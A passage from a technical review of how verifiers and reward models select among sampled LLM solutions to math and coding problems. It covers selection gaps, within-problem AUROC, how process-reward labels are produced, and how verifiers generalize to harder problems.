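Hu applied this accounting to the 1,055 programming problems in LiveCodeBench. The solver, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote five programs per problem in each of three runs, which left 2,888 cases that every selector had handled.

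| Way of choosing | Accuracy | Wrong first answers fixed | Right first answers spoiled | Selection gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 72.33% | 0 | 0 | 11.74 |
| Language model from a different family | 74.31% | 175 | 118 | 9.76 |
| Model-written tests | 75.03% | 80 | 2 | 9.04 |
| Language model from the same family | 75.83% | 199 | 98 | 8.24 |
| Public tests | 80.47% | 235 | 0 | 3.60 |
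| Perfect selector | 84.07% | 339 | 0 | 0 |

The same-family language model and the model-written tests have similar accuracy, with a difference within statistical error, but they fail in quite different ways. The language model fixed 59% of the recoverable cases, but it also replaced 98 right answers with wrong ones, which cancelled nearly half of its gain. The model-written tests did almost no harm because they rarely changed which program was selected. At least one candidate passed them in only 36% of cases, and in the rest the selector usually returned the first program.

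The tests were also inaccurate when they did run. Hu measured how often each verifier agreed with the official labels on individual programs, which the paper calls *fidelity*. Public tests, which come with each problem, agreed on 93% of programs, and model-written tests agreed on 53%. Hu has not ruled out that the public tests overlap with the official grading tests, so the 93% is best read as an upper bound. Even a perfect selector would have failed in the 15.93% of cases where all five programs were wrong.

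Hu compared other ways of choosing an answer with majority vote on 250 problems from the harder subjects of MATH level 5, with three runs on each. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points when a language model from the solver's family chose the answer and by 1.9 points when the model came from another family. It rose by 4.67 points with a symbolic rule that groups different notations of the same number or expression, then picks from the strongest group. The rule never checks reasoning, so the gain shows that the ordinary vote had been splitting correct answers, but it is not evidence about verifiers.

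Selectors had very little room to improve accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science questions mentioned earlier. The first candidate was right in 47.64% of cases and coverage with five candidates was 50.67%, an oracle gap of 3.03 points. In 88% of the pools, all five candidates chose the same letter. The same-family language model fixed 5 cases and spoiled 15. Nearly all the wrong answers were the solver's failures, at least with five attempts and these sampling settings.

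### Competition mathematics in 2026

AIMO 3, the third progress prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a contest for AI systems with problems up to International Mathematical Olympiad level. Entrants had five hours on a single H100 graphics processor to answer 50 problems, whose answers were whole numbers from 0 to 99,999. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with up to eight attempts per problem and a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts. Over 21 runs, the average score was 39.3 and the best was 42. The contest's hosts found that the same model solved about 45.5 problems at least once when given 20 attempts at each (pass@20, 95% interval 43 to 48), and about 49 when given 100 (pass@100).

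Nitarach attributes the difference between 42 and 45.5 to selection and calls it six points, but it is 3.5. The average run is about six points below 45.5. Neither difference properly measures the selection gap, because the votes and the coverage figure come from different samples and pool sizes. Some problems that the model solved at least once in 20 attempts would have had no correct candidate in a pool of eight. The figures make a selection gap likely but don't establish its size.

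*Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026), a talk by a contestant from Sakana AI, draws on the same analysis by the hosts. It reports that an open model's pass@20 was 47, the score needed for the overall prize, and that no entrant reached that score. The talk contrasts contest problems with factoring a large integer, where the factors are hard to find but one multiplication confirms them. In contest mathematics, a solver can often reach the right number without producing anything as easy to check.

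*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives a stricter breakdown. Its selector is a knockout tournament in which a small language model compares two solutions several times, each time on a different aspect, such as logical soundness or edge cases. The solution with more votes advances. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5-mini judged solutions by GPT-5.2. The problems came from AIME, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers many academic fields, and a chess task that asks for a legal move.

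The percentages below are for pools of 16. The last column gives the selection failures as a fraction of the problems a perfect selector would have solved.

| Problems | Solver | Solved | No correct candidate | Correct candidate not chosen | Selection failures among solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% | 0 of 149 |
| AIME | GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 13.3% | 1.3% | 2 of 130 |
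| HMMT | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1% | 34.4% | 6.5% | 6 of 61 |
| HMMT | GPT-5.2 | 41.9% | 57.0% | 1.1% | 1 of 40 |
| HLE | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.0% | 34.3% | 13.7% | 41 of 197 |
| HLE | GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 72.0% | 12.7% | 38 of 84 |
| Chess | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0% | 0 of 299 |
| Chess | GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 19.0% | 8.7% | 26 of 243 |

On HMMT with GPT-5.2, a perfect selector would have solved only one more problem out of 93, so almost all the remaining improvement had to come from the solver. On HLE with the same model, selection failures made up only 13% of all problems, but the tournament missed a correct candidate on 45% of the problems where it had one. The 13% figure alone would hide that much of the benefit of a better solver would be lost without a better selector.

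These figures are for the tournament, and a cruder selector would have failed more often. With eight GPT-5.2 solutions per HMMT problem, the tournament solved 37 of the 93 problems and majority vote solved 25. Coverage must be at least as high as the best selector's accuracy, so even without knowing coverage, we can conclude that at least 12 of the vote's failures were selection failures if both methods chose from the same candidates.

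### Separating scarcity from poor ranking

A verifier may select well on MATH and badly on olympiad problems because it scores solutions to harder problems less accurately. The drop may also occur only because fewer of those solutions are correct, which by itself lowers the highest precision the verifier can reach. The accuracy of the selected solutions is not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

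Looking only at problems with a correct candidate does not solve this. Iyengar writes success as the chance that a correct candidate exists times the chance that the selector picks a correct one when one exists. The second chance depends on how many candidates are correct as well as on the verifier. The verifier in the precision-ceiling table accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. Using it, the same table's selector returns a correct solution 91% of the time from a pool of 16 with eight correct solutions, but only 46% of the time when the pool has one.

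A fairer test measures how well the verifier ranks solutions to the same problem. *Within-problem AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong solution to the same problem, counting ties as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Adding more wrong solutions of the same sort doesn't change the expected value, because the measure is an average over pairs of one correct and one wrong solution.

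Many papers instead pool the solutions to all problems before forming pairs. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows what goes wrong, using the identity

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC,

where λ is the share of pairs whose two solutions answer the same problem. A score that depends only on the question has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5, but it can have a high pooled one. For example, take an easy problem with nine correct solutions out of ten and a hard problem with one correct out of ten. A useless verifier gives every solution to the easy problem 0.8 and every solution to the hard problem 0.3. There are 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong solution. In 81 of them, the correct solution answers the easy problem and the wrong one the hard problem, so the correct one scores higher. Another 18 pairs are ties, and the last pair is the wrong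 way round. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, though the verifier has not told any two solutions to the same problem apart.

Real verifiers show a milder version of this. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found a value of 0.79 pooled and 0.75 within tasks. The verifier tended to give higher scores to all patches for issues that the solver often fixed, with a correlation of 0.59 between an issue's average score and its solve rate. This helps predict which issues a system will fix, but it can't help choose between two patches for the same issue. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports both measures where the distinction matters. To test whether two methods differ, it resamples whole problems instead of single solutions, since solutions to the same problem are not independent.

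Guan and Du provide a similar measure for competition problems, the rate at which the verifier preferred a correct solution to a wrong one. With GPT-5.2 as the solver, this rate was 85.6% on AIME, 82.9% on HMMT and 78.4% on HLE. The share of problems solved with 16 candidates fell from 85.3% on AIME to 41.9% on HMMT and 15.3% on HLE. From AIME to HMMT, the share solved halved, while the verifier's rate fell by less than three points. Although the verifier became less accurate, most of the drop in problems solved came from the solver's lack of correct solutions.

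Within-problem AUROC is undefined when all the solutions to a problem are right or all are wrong, so the hardest problems drop out of the average. It is better to compute a value for each problem before averaging, because pooling pairs across problems gives more weight to those with a more even split of correct and wrong solutions. A pool of 16 solutions has 64 mixed pairs if eight are correct but only 15 if one is. AUROC also weights all pairs equally, whereas best-of-N depends on the highest scores. A low value doesn't distinguish random noise from a stable bias.

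For verifiers that only accept or reject, *balanced accuracy* plays a similar role. It is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. Ordinary accuracy is misleading when few solutions are correct. If 1% are correct, a verifier that rejects everything is 99% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. However, balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, which is wrong for selecting from a pool with few correct solutions. A verifier with true and false accept rates of 90% and 10% has a balanced accuracy of 90%, and so does one with rates of 81% and 1%. At a solve rate of 1%, the precision ceiling is 8% for the first and 45% for the second. Papers should therefore report both accept rates alongside balanced accuracy.

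The most direct control is to match the pools by drawing, from the labelled solutions, sub-pools with the same composition at every difficulty level, say 4 correct and 12 wrong, and running the selector on those. Random choice is then right 25% of the time at every level, so a lower score on olympiad problems means that the selector is worse at telling those solutions apart. A solver that succeeds on 1% of its attempts needs about 400 attempts on average to produce four correct solutions, so this method can require a lot of sampling. Matched pools also exclude problems the solver never gets right and fix the share of correct solutions, so the resulting accuracy is not what a user would experience.

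### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

All of these measures depend on the labels, and in mathematics a label based on the final answer also accepts solutions that reach it through invalid reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people checked solutions with correct answers for serious faults: missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. They ignored slips that did not affect the result.

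One problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for all x between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct assumed that the quadratic equals 1 at both ends of the interval and −1 in the middle, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. The model checked that this quadratic meets the condition, then declared 17 the maximum. The answer is correct, but the solution omits the hard half of the problem, which is showing that no other quadratic does better. In another case, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave the right answer to an AIME question, 245, after seven steps with headings that described calculations but didn't carry any out.

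When a reward model chose among 256 candidates from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning was higher on AIME and Omni-MATH than on the easier MATH set. On AIME, Qwen's mathematical models had lower rates than general-purpose Llama models, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. These rates may not carry over to newer models, because the solvers tested do not write the long reasoning of current systems and the human checks covered only about 100 problems per set.

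Coverage needs only one matching answer among N candidates, so lucky answers raise it more than they raise best-of-N accuracy. On AIME, Wang, Yang and colleagues found a large gap between the two when a program compared final answers, but a much smaller one when people checked the reasoning. Part of the apparent selection gap had come from solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

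Suppose the single correct candidate for problem 7 in the ten-problem example was a fluke of this kind. Problem 7 then counts as a solver's failure instead of a selector's, and the verifier's low score for that candidate was correct. Coverage falls from 80% to 70%, and the selection gap falls from 30 points to 20. Because flukes are more common on harder problems, labels based on final answers tend to exaggerate how much worse selectors get on those problems.

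Random guessing adds to the problem when there are few possible answers. A solver that guessed at random among four options would reach 76% coverage in five attempts. With AIMO 3's 100,000 possible answers, 100 random guesses would include the right answer only 0.1% of the time, although a solver can still spot a pattern and guess from that.

### Pool size and trusted labels

A solver that produces no correct candidate in one pool may still produce one in a larger pool. For gpt-oss-120b, the hosts' figures imply that between three and four AIMO 3 problems had no correct solution in 20 attempts but had at least one in 100. If the selector failed to pick those correct solutions, the same problems would count as solver failures at N = 20 attempts and selector failures at N = 100. A selection gap therefore means little without its N, and two systems can be compared only at the same N or across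 a whole curve of N values.

Drawing more samples under a fixed time limit can weaken the solver, because each attempt gets less time. Under AIMO 3's time limit, Nitarach raised the number of attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20b from 8 to 32 per problem. The success rate per attempt fell from 61% to 52%, and the score fell from an average of 31 to 26.

The labels used to test a verifier have to be more reliable than the verifier itself. Hu had to drop one LiveCodeBench case from the detailed accounting because the grader passed the returned program but had failed every stored candidate, including that one. For olympiad proofs, the only labels may be marks from human experts or from another language model. If a model does the marking and misses the same errors as the verifier, flawed proofs will be counted as correct, and the selection gap will look smaller than it is.

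Labels are also scarce for problems no one has solved yet, where people need them most. Hu proposes using a small labelled audit before deployment to estimate the oracle gap, and looking into a verifier only if the gap is large enough to be worth pursuing. For GPQA-Diamond, 594 labelled cases were enough to show that the gap was about three points. A small audit can detect a large gap but not small differences between selectors. On the 93 HMMT problems, one problem changes the result by 1.1 points, which equals the selection failure rate that Guan and Du report for GPT-5.2.

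## Where training labels come from, and why they thin out on hard problems

Training a verifier takes far more labels than testing one, and the training labels are usually less reliable. For an outcome reward model, a program can produce the labels by comparing final answers with a reference. A process reward model needs a label for each step, which can come from a person, a language model, or attempts to complete the solution from that step onward.

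### People, completions and verdicts

Lightman and colleagues gave PRM800K's labellers the final answer to each problem but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. Labellers marked a correct step as positive if it made progress and neutral if it didn't. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, so the data probably contain some errors.

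Because this labour is expensive, Lightman and colleagues mostly asked people to label solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from their best reward model so far. In a smaller simulation, where a large reward model replaced the human labellers, choosing solutions in a similar way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. They discarded about a quarter of the 1,085,590 labels they collected, because the labels were quality checks or came from tasks that the labeller could not complete. Labellers were probably unable to complete tasks more often when the problems were harder.

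Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the person with a second solver, the *completer*:

1. Cut a model-written solution off after the step in question.
2. Have the completer write the rest several times, usually eight.
3. Compare each final answer with the reference answer.
4. Give the step a *hard label* of "good" if at least one answer matches, or a *soft label* equal to the share that match.

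They labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems this way, with Llemma-7B as the completer. The method needs no human labellers, but it needs a reference answer, so it cannot label a proof. It also takes a lot of compute. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that a ten-step solution needs 80 completions at eight per step.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used a binary search to find the first error in a wrong solution with less computation. They ran completions from the solution's midpoint. If any reached the correct answer, they searched the second half for the error, and otherwise the first half. By also reusing old completions, they got 75 times as many labels from the same amount of computation.

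The third source is a language model acting as judge. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check solutions step by step. Like a human annotator, the judge marks the first error or reports that there is none. This takes one long response per solution instead of dozens of completions, but the judge has to understand the mathematics.

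### Sound steps that look wrong

Suppose a step is sound and the completer reaches the right answer from it with probability q. All N completions fail with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, and when that happens, the step is wrongly labeled "wrong". On an easy problem with q = 60%, all eight of eight completions fail less than 0.1% of the time. On a hard problem with q = 2%, they all fail 85% of the time. Reducing that rate to 5% would take 149 completions per step, or about 1,500 for a ten-step solution.

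The olympiad problem from the first section falls in between. If the solver has a 9 in 64 chance of success after a correct opening remark, the remark gets the wrong label 30% of the time.

Early steps are most at risk of being mislabelled, because most of the work still lies ahead. Zhang and colleagues discard everything after the first step labelled wrong, so a fully correct solution can contribute only a single, mislabelled step. A binary search for the first error can also go wrong, since a false failure at the midpoint sends it into a half that contains no error.

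Ding and colleagues found this pattern on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if any. They estimated how often each of four small open models solved each question, then used the same models as completers. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on questions the completer rarely solved.

### Flawed steps that look right

The opposite error, labeling a flawed step as good, occurs when a completion recovers from the mistake or guesses the answer. In the olympiad attempt, the false claim about roots led to the correct final answer. A completion continuing from that claim could easily do the same, and the claim would then be labeled good. If each completion has a 10% chance of recovering from a flawed step, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight will recover.

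More completions make this error more common. With the 149 completions needed to protect a sound step on the hard problem, a flawed step with a 2% recovery rate is labelled "good" 95% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues found this trade-off when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four completions and less accurate with more. That 86% accuracy was on grade-school problems, where sound steps seldom fail.

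A stronger completer doesn't solve the problem either, because it is also better at repairing mistakes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared completion labels with human labels from PRM800K, which covers the harder MATH problems. Across seven Qwen2.5 models, the completion labels' accuracy ranged from 61% to 67%. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63%, slightly less than a math-specialized model with 1.5 billion.

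Zhang and colleagues found that requiring more than one success to label a step good gave worse verifiers. But *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps labelled good on very few successes tend to act like mislabelled errors in training. Both findings are plausible, because one success in eight could come from a sound step on a hard problem or from a lucky recovery after a wrong one, and there is no way to tell which from the count alone.

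### Validity and the chance of finishing

A step is *valid* if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Completions estimate something else:

q = P(this completer reaches the right answer | the problem and the steps so far).

This quantity, q, depends on the completer. The same valid step might have q = 2% for a small model and 60% for a larger one. Wang, Li and colleagues also found that their labels got markedly worse when they removed the test questions from the completer's training data.

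In reinforcement learning, a model that predicts q is called a value model. Papers on reasoning often use "process reward model" both for value models and for models that predict whether a step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the score as the probability that a step is correct, while *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that the final answer is correct.

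The difference affects how a selector should combine step scores. Suppose the chance of finishing correctly rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 over a sound four-step solution. The last score already reflects the whole solution, but the product of all four is only 0.11 because it counts the early uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for verifiers trained on completion labels, and the product or minimum worked best for those trained on human or judge labels.

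### Comparing the three sources

Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, trained process reward models on each kind of label, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They tested the reward models on best-of-8 selection among solutions generated by that same Qwen model, with results averaged over seven benchmarks, and on ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the reward model finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one.

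| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1, GSM8K | F1, MATH | F1, OlympiadBench | F1, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Completions (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Judge (new data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

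Training on the new completion labels produced the best selector, and training on human labels produced the best error detector on everything harder than GSM8K. In the cleanest comparison, between the two middle rows, which use the same solutions, completion labels did better on grade-school problems but much worse on olympiad problems. The human labels cover different problems and a different solver, so their advantage may not come entirely from label quality.

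The verifiers' errors partly match the arithmetic. The verifier trained on the new completion labels accepted 91% of sound GSM8K solutions but only 41% of sound OlympiadBench solutions, as one would expect if many sound steps in its training data had been labeled as wrong. The judge-trained verifier accepted 97% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions. But the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd data erred in the opposite direction, accepting 94% of sound OlympiadBench solutions and locating the first error in only 7% of flawed ones.

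Best-of-8 accuracy hid these differences because it counts only final answers. Zhang and colleagues had people check Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's correct answers and found flawed reasoning in 5.1% of them on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. A verifier that correctly rejects these flawed solutions can therefore get a lower best-of-8 score. None of the four verifiers in the table beat majority vote, which scored 66.2%, so best-of-8 gave little evidence that any of them was a good selector.

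Some process reward models seem to have become outcome reward models in practice. Four of the public models that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest step score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in over 40% of solutions.

Both Wang, Li and colleagues and Luo and colleagues had found earlier that automatic labels beat PRM800K, but they measured the accuracy of selected answers on GSM8K and MATH. Wang, Li and colleagues attributed their result to having more data and to the mismatch between PRM800K's solutions, which came from GPT-4, and the LLaMA solutions they were ranking. Accuracy on final answers is the right test for someone who needs only a number, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a verifier can check a proof.

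### Keeping only labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by keeping a solution only if the complet ​ions and the judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. Training on them gave an average F1 of 46.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 40.1 for completion labels and 46.5 for judge labels on the full set. The filtered data therefore worked about as well as the full set of judge labels, at less than half the size.

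The benefit was clearer at a larger scale. Hard and soft labels performed about equally on the full 3 million examples, but after the filter cut these to 1.5 million, hard labels gave an F1 of 66.5 and soft labels 49.3. The final 7-billion-parameter verifier reached an F1 of 73.5 at detecting errors, which was better than GPT-4o acting as a judge (61.9) but worse than o1-mini (87.9), a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. The verifier also beat majority vote on all seven selection benchmarks, with an average of 67.6%.

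Filtering can make labels scarcer on hard problems. Even if the judge never errs, a sound step with a 2% completion rate passes the filter only 15% of the time, while one with a 60% rate almost always passes. Other methods drop hard questions entirely. Luo and colleagues removed questions that were too hard or too easy for their model, and Ding and colleagues ran step-by-step completions only on questions that the completer solved often enough. These choices reduce label errors, but they shift the training data towards problems the completer can already solve.

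The two sources can also agree on a wrong label. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in the filter, found the first error in 63% of flawed GSM8K solutions but only 37% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. If the judge misses an error that the completer repairs, both sources mark the step correct and the filter keeps the wrong label. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) argues more generally that judges with shared errors provide less evidence than their agreement suggests.

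In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues kept only steps where several language models agreed on the error's location. With 400,000 examples per data set, reward models trained on their labels selected solutions better than models trained on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd. But they had combined and relabelled those two sets, so the gain may come from more varied data as well as from the filter.

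### Correcting the labels

Later methods address particular labeling errors. Xie and colleagues have a small language model read each successful completion and count it as a failure if it explicitly corrects the step being labeled. This raised label accuracy for all seven completers, to between 67% and 69%. Combined with a training method that revises doubtful labels, it raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 57.4. Zhang and colleagues reached 73.5, but with 1.5 million training examples instead of 128,000.

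Ding and colleagues adjust for the completer's ability by dividing a step's success rate by the completer's solve rate on the whole question, capping the result at 1. If 30% of completions from a step succeed and the completer solves the whole question 60% of the time, the step gets 0.5. They apply these soft labels near the first detected error, where mistakes are most common. Their verifiers reached an F1 of 59.1 and outperformed ones trained on the human-labeled PRM800K, so completion labels need not be worse than human ones. But a step with no successful completions still gets 0, whatever the solve rate.

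Eight failures are weak evidence, since the true success rate could still be up to about 31% at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues therefore train a verifier to predict both the success rate and how reliable that prediction is. On problems that combine text and images, this improved best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the base model. The method makes q a better estimate, but q still measures the chance of finishing.

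*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier without using completions. The verifier assigns each partial solution a probability pₜ of containing an error, and training compares a weighted average of these probabilities with whether the final answer was wrong. The weights are proportional to exp(pₜ/α), so the highest probabilities count most, and α controls by how much. Trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions without its step labels, a 7-billion-parameter verifier had an average F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for one trained on completion labels.

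Jia and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers trained on human step labels still do better. Their method also assumes that every step is sound when the final answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues found that 43% of Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers contained flawed reasoning. If the same rate holds for training problems of that difficulty, 43% of the solutions labeled sound would be mislabeled.

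## What happens to rankings when problems get harder than the training set

Better labels would solve only part of the problem. Even if a verifier were trained on flawless labels for MATH problems, olympiad problems would still differ from its training data. The questions are new, and the solutions often come from a newer solver. Solutions are also longer, errors are harder to spot, and fewer candidates are correct. These changes tend to occur together, so a fall in best-of-N accuracy doesn't show which of them caused it, or whether the verifier ranks solutions any worse.

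### Longer solutions and subtler errors

The solutions in *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) show some of these changes. They come from twelve open Qwen and Llama models. Three doctoral-level mathematics experts looked for the first error in each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The benchmark excludes about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The table covers the remaining solutions that contain an error.

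| Flawed solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Ten steps or more | 3% | 18% | 34% | 29% |
| Right final answer despite the error | 3% | 16% | 24% | 34% |
| First three experts agreed | 67% | 59% | 53% | 48% |

The experts disagreed more often on the harder problems, even though they had reference solutions. The third row partly reflects the sampling, because Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Still, a verifier that recognised only wrong final answers could catch nearly every flawed GSM8K solution in this set but would miss a third of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

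Subtle errors also occur on fairly ordinary questions. In one problem that Lightman and colleagues reproduce, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match again. The incorrect solution counts five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one per colour, and gets 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either, so the answer is 1/3. Their process reward model did not detect the mistake, although the solver got this problem right in 18.5% of attempts.

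A process reward model has more chances to reject a sound solution when the solution is longer. The verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on their new completion labels accepted 91% of sound GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps. If its errors are independent across steps, it wrongly rejects about 1.8% of steps. At that rate it should accept 85% of sound OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. It accepted 41%, so length explains only a small part of the drop, and the verifier must have rejected sound olympiad steps much more often. For reasoning traces of 100 steps, though, even the GSM8K error rate would mean accepting only 16% of sound solutions.

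A shortage of correct candidates, by contrast, lowers accuracy without making the verifier any worse.

### New questions and new solvers

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish question shift from step shift, both introduced in the first section. They illustrate step shift with a puzzle about five numbers whose pairwise sums are known. GPT-4o analyses the sums, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model sets up equations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model tries out cases and gets the answer wrong. A verifier trained on only one of these models' solutions can learn to rely on stylistic habits that correlate with correct answers in that model's work but not in another's.

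To measure question shift, Zhu and colleagues mapped the questions of GSM8K, MATH and an olympiad benchmark with a model that places texts of similar meaning close together. MATH and the olympiad questions lay closer to each other than either did to GSM8K, so by this measure, moving from MATH to olympiads is a smaller shift than moving from GSM8K to MATH. But a textbook inequality and an olympiad inequality can use almost the same words, so distance on the map is a poor guide to how hard a solution is to check.

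They also tried to address the two shifts separately by giving the verifier either similar questions or similar steps to consult. Similar questions raised its ProcessBench F1 by 9.3 points on GSM8K but only 3.5 on Omni-MATH, while similar steps raised it by 1.9 on GSM8K and 5.4 on Omni-MATH. If the example questions worked mainly by repairing question shift, we would expect them to help more on Omni-MATH's olympiad problems than on GSM8K. The two treatments are also not fully separate, because the example steps come from solutions to similar questions.

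A cleaner test of step shift changes only the solver and keeps the questions and verifier fixed. In Iyengar's test of this kind, which compared two Llama models on MATH-500, changing the solver mainly moved the scores up or down. This affects which solutions are accepted or rejected, but not how one solver's candidates are ranked.

### Reward models that kept working

Lightman and colleagues tested the same solver on questions from new exams, including the American Mathematics Competitions and the Advanced Placement tests that US high-school students take for university credit. They report 224 questions in total, although the counts for the separate exams add up to 234. With 100 candidates per question, the process reward model picked a correct answer on 72.9% of all questions, the outcome reward model on 63.8% and majority vote on 61.3%.

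| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |

The chemistry result is the most interesting because the step labels came only from mathematics problems. But the samples are small, and the process reward model's lead over majority vote in physics is only two questions. The outcome reward model scored below majority vote on all three AP exams but 16 points above it on the mathematics competitions. Both reward models started from GPT-4, so a strong base model didn't guarantee that a verifier would transfer to new subjects.

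The AP questions were unfamiliar to this solver but fairly easy, as the vote's results show. MATH itself provides better evidence about difficulty. Lightman and colleagues split its problems into fifths by the solver's success rate. The process reward model beat the outcome reward model in every fifth, and extra samples helped most in the hardest one. In one case, the process reward model chose a valid simplification of tan 100° + 4 sin 100° to −√3 from 1,860 candidates, although the solver succeeded only 0.1% of the time. At that rate, about two of the candidates would be correct. An accept-or-reject verifier would have to reject about 99.9% of wrong solutions to have an even chance of returning a correct one. Lightman and colleagues picked this example by hand, but they say the verifier regularly found correct solutions to problems with solve rates of a few percent. So on familiar kinds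 of problem, a good verifier can still find correct solutions when they are rare.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested harder problems more directly. They trained solvers and reward models on MATH levels 1 to 3, then evaluated them on all five levels of MATH-500. The models were 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model, and the main training data were the easier problems in PRM800K. Their best reward model was trained on both step labels and final-answer labels.

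*Weighted voting*, the selector that worked best, adds up the verifier's scores for all solutions with the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. One level 5 problem gives a robot's speed as 1 kilometre in 2.5 hours and asks how far it goes in 90 seconds. The wrong answer, 36 metres, had 139 votes and a total score of 11.3. The right answer, 10 metres, had 99 votes and a total of 23.7. Weighted voting returns the right answer here if correct solutions score, on average, at least 1.4 times as high as the wrong ones, and they scored about 2.9 times as high.

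The 34-billion-parameter models reached 52.5% on MATH-500 with 1,024 samples per problem, while majority vote with the same easy-trained solver reached 46.0% with 256. Both figures cover all five difficulty levels. In Sun and colleagues' plots, weighted voting beats majority vote by more on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier levels. They conclude that verifiers generalise from easy to hard problems better than solvers do.

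The results show that verifiers trained on easy problems carried useful information about harder ones. The stronger conclusion is doubtful, because majority vote is often already right on easy problems, and a larger gain on hard problems could simply reflect more room for improvement. Best-of-N was clearly worse than weighted voting and only roughly competitive with majority vote. Sun and colleagues suspect that choosing the highest-scoring solution exploited errors in the verifier.

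Their programming experiment allows a fairer comparison because it includes coverage. Code Llama models were trained on the introductory problems in the APPS set of programming tasks, and outcome reward models of the same size then chose among 16 programs. The last column gives the share of the oracle gap that selection recovered.

| Model size | Problems | One attempt | Best-of-16 | Coverage | Gap recovered |
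|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Introductory | 11.0% | 19.0% | 39.0% | 29% |
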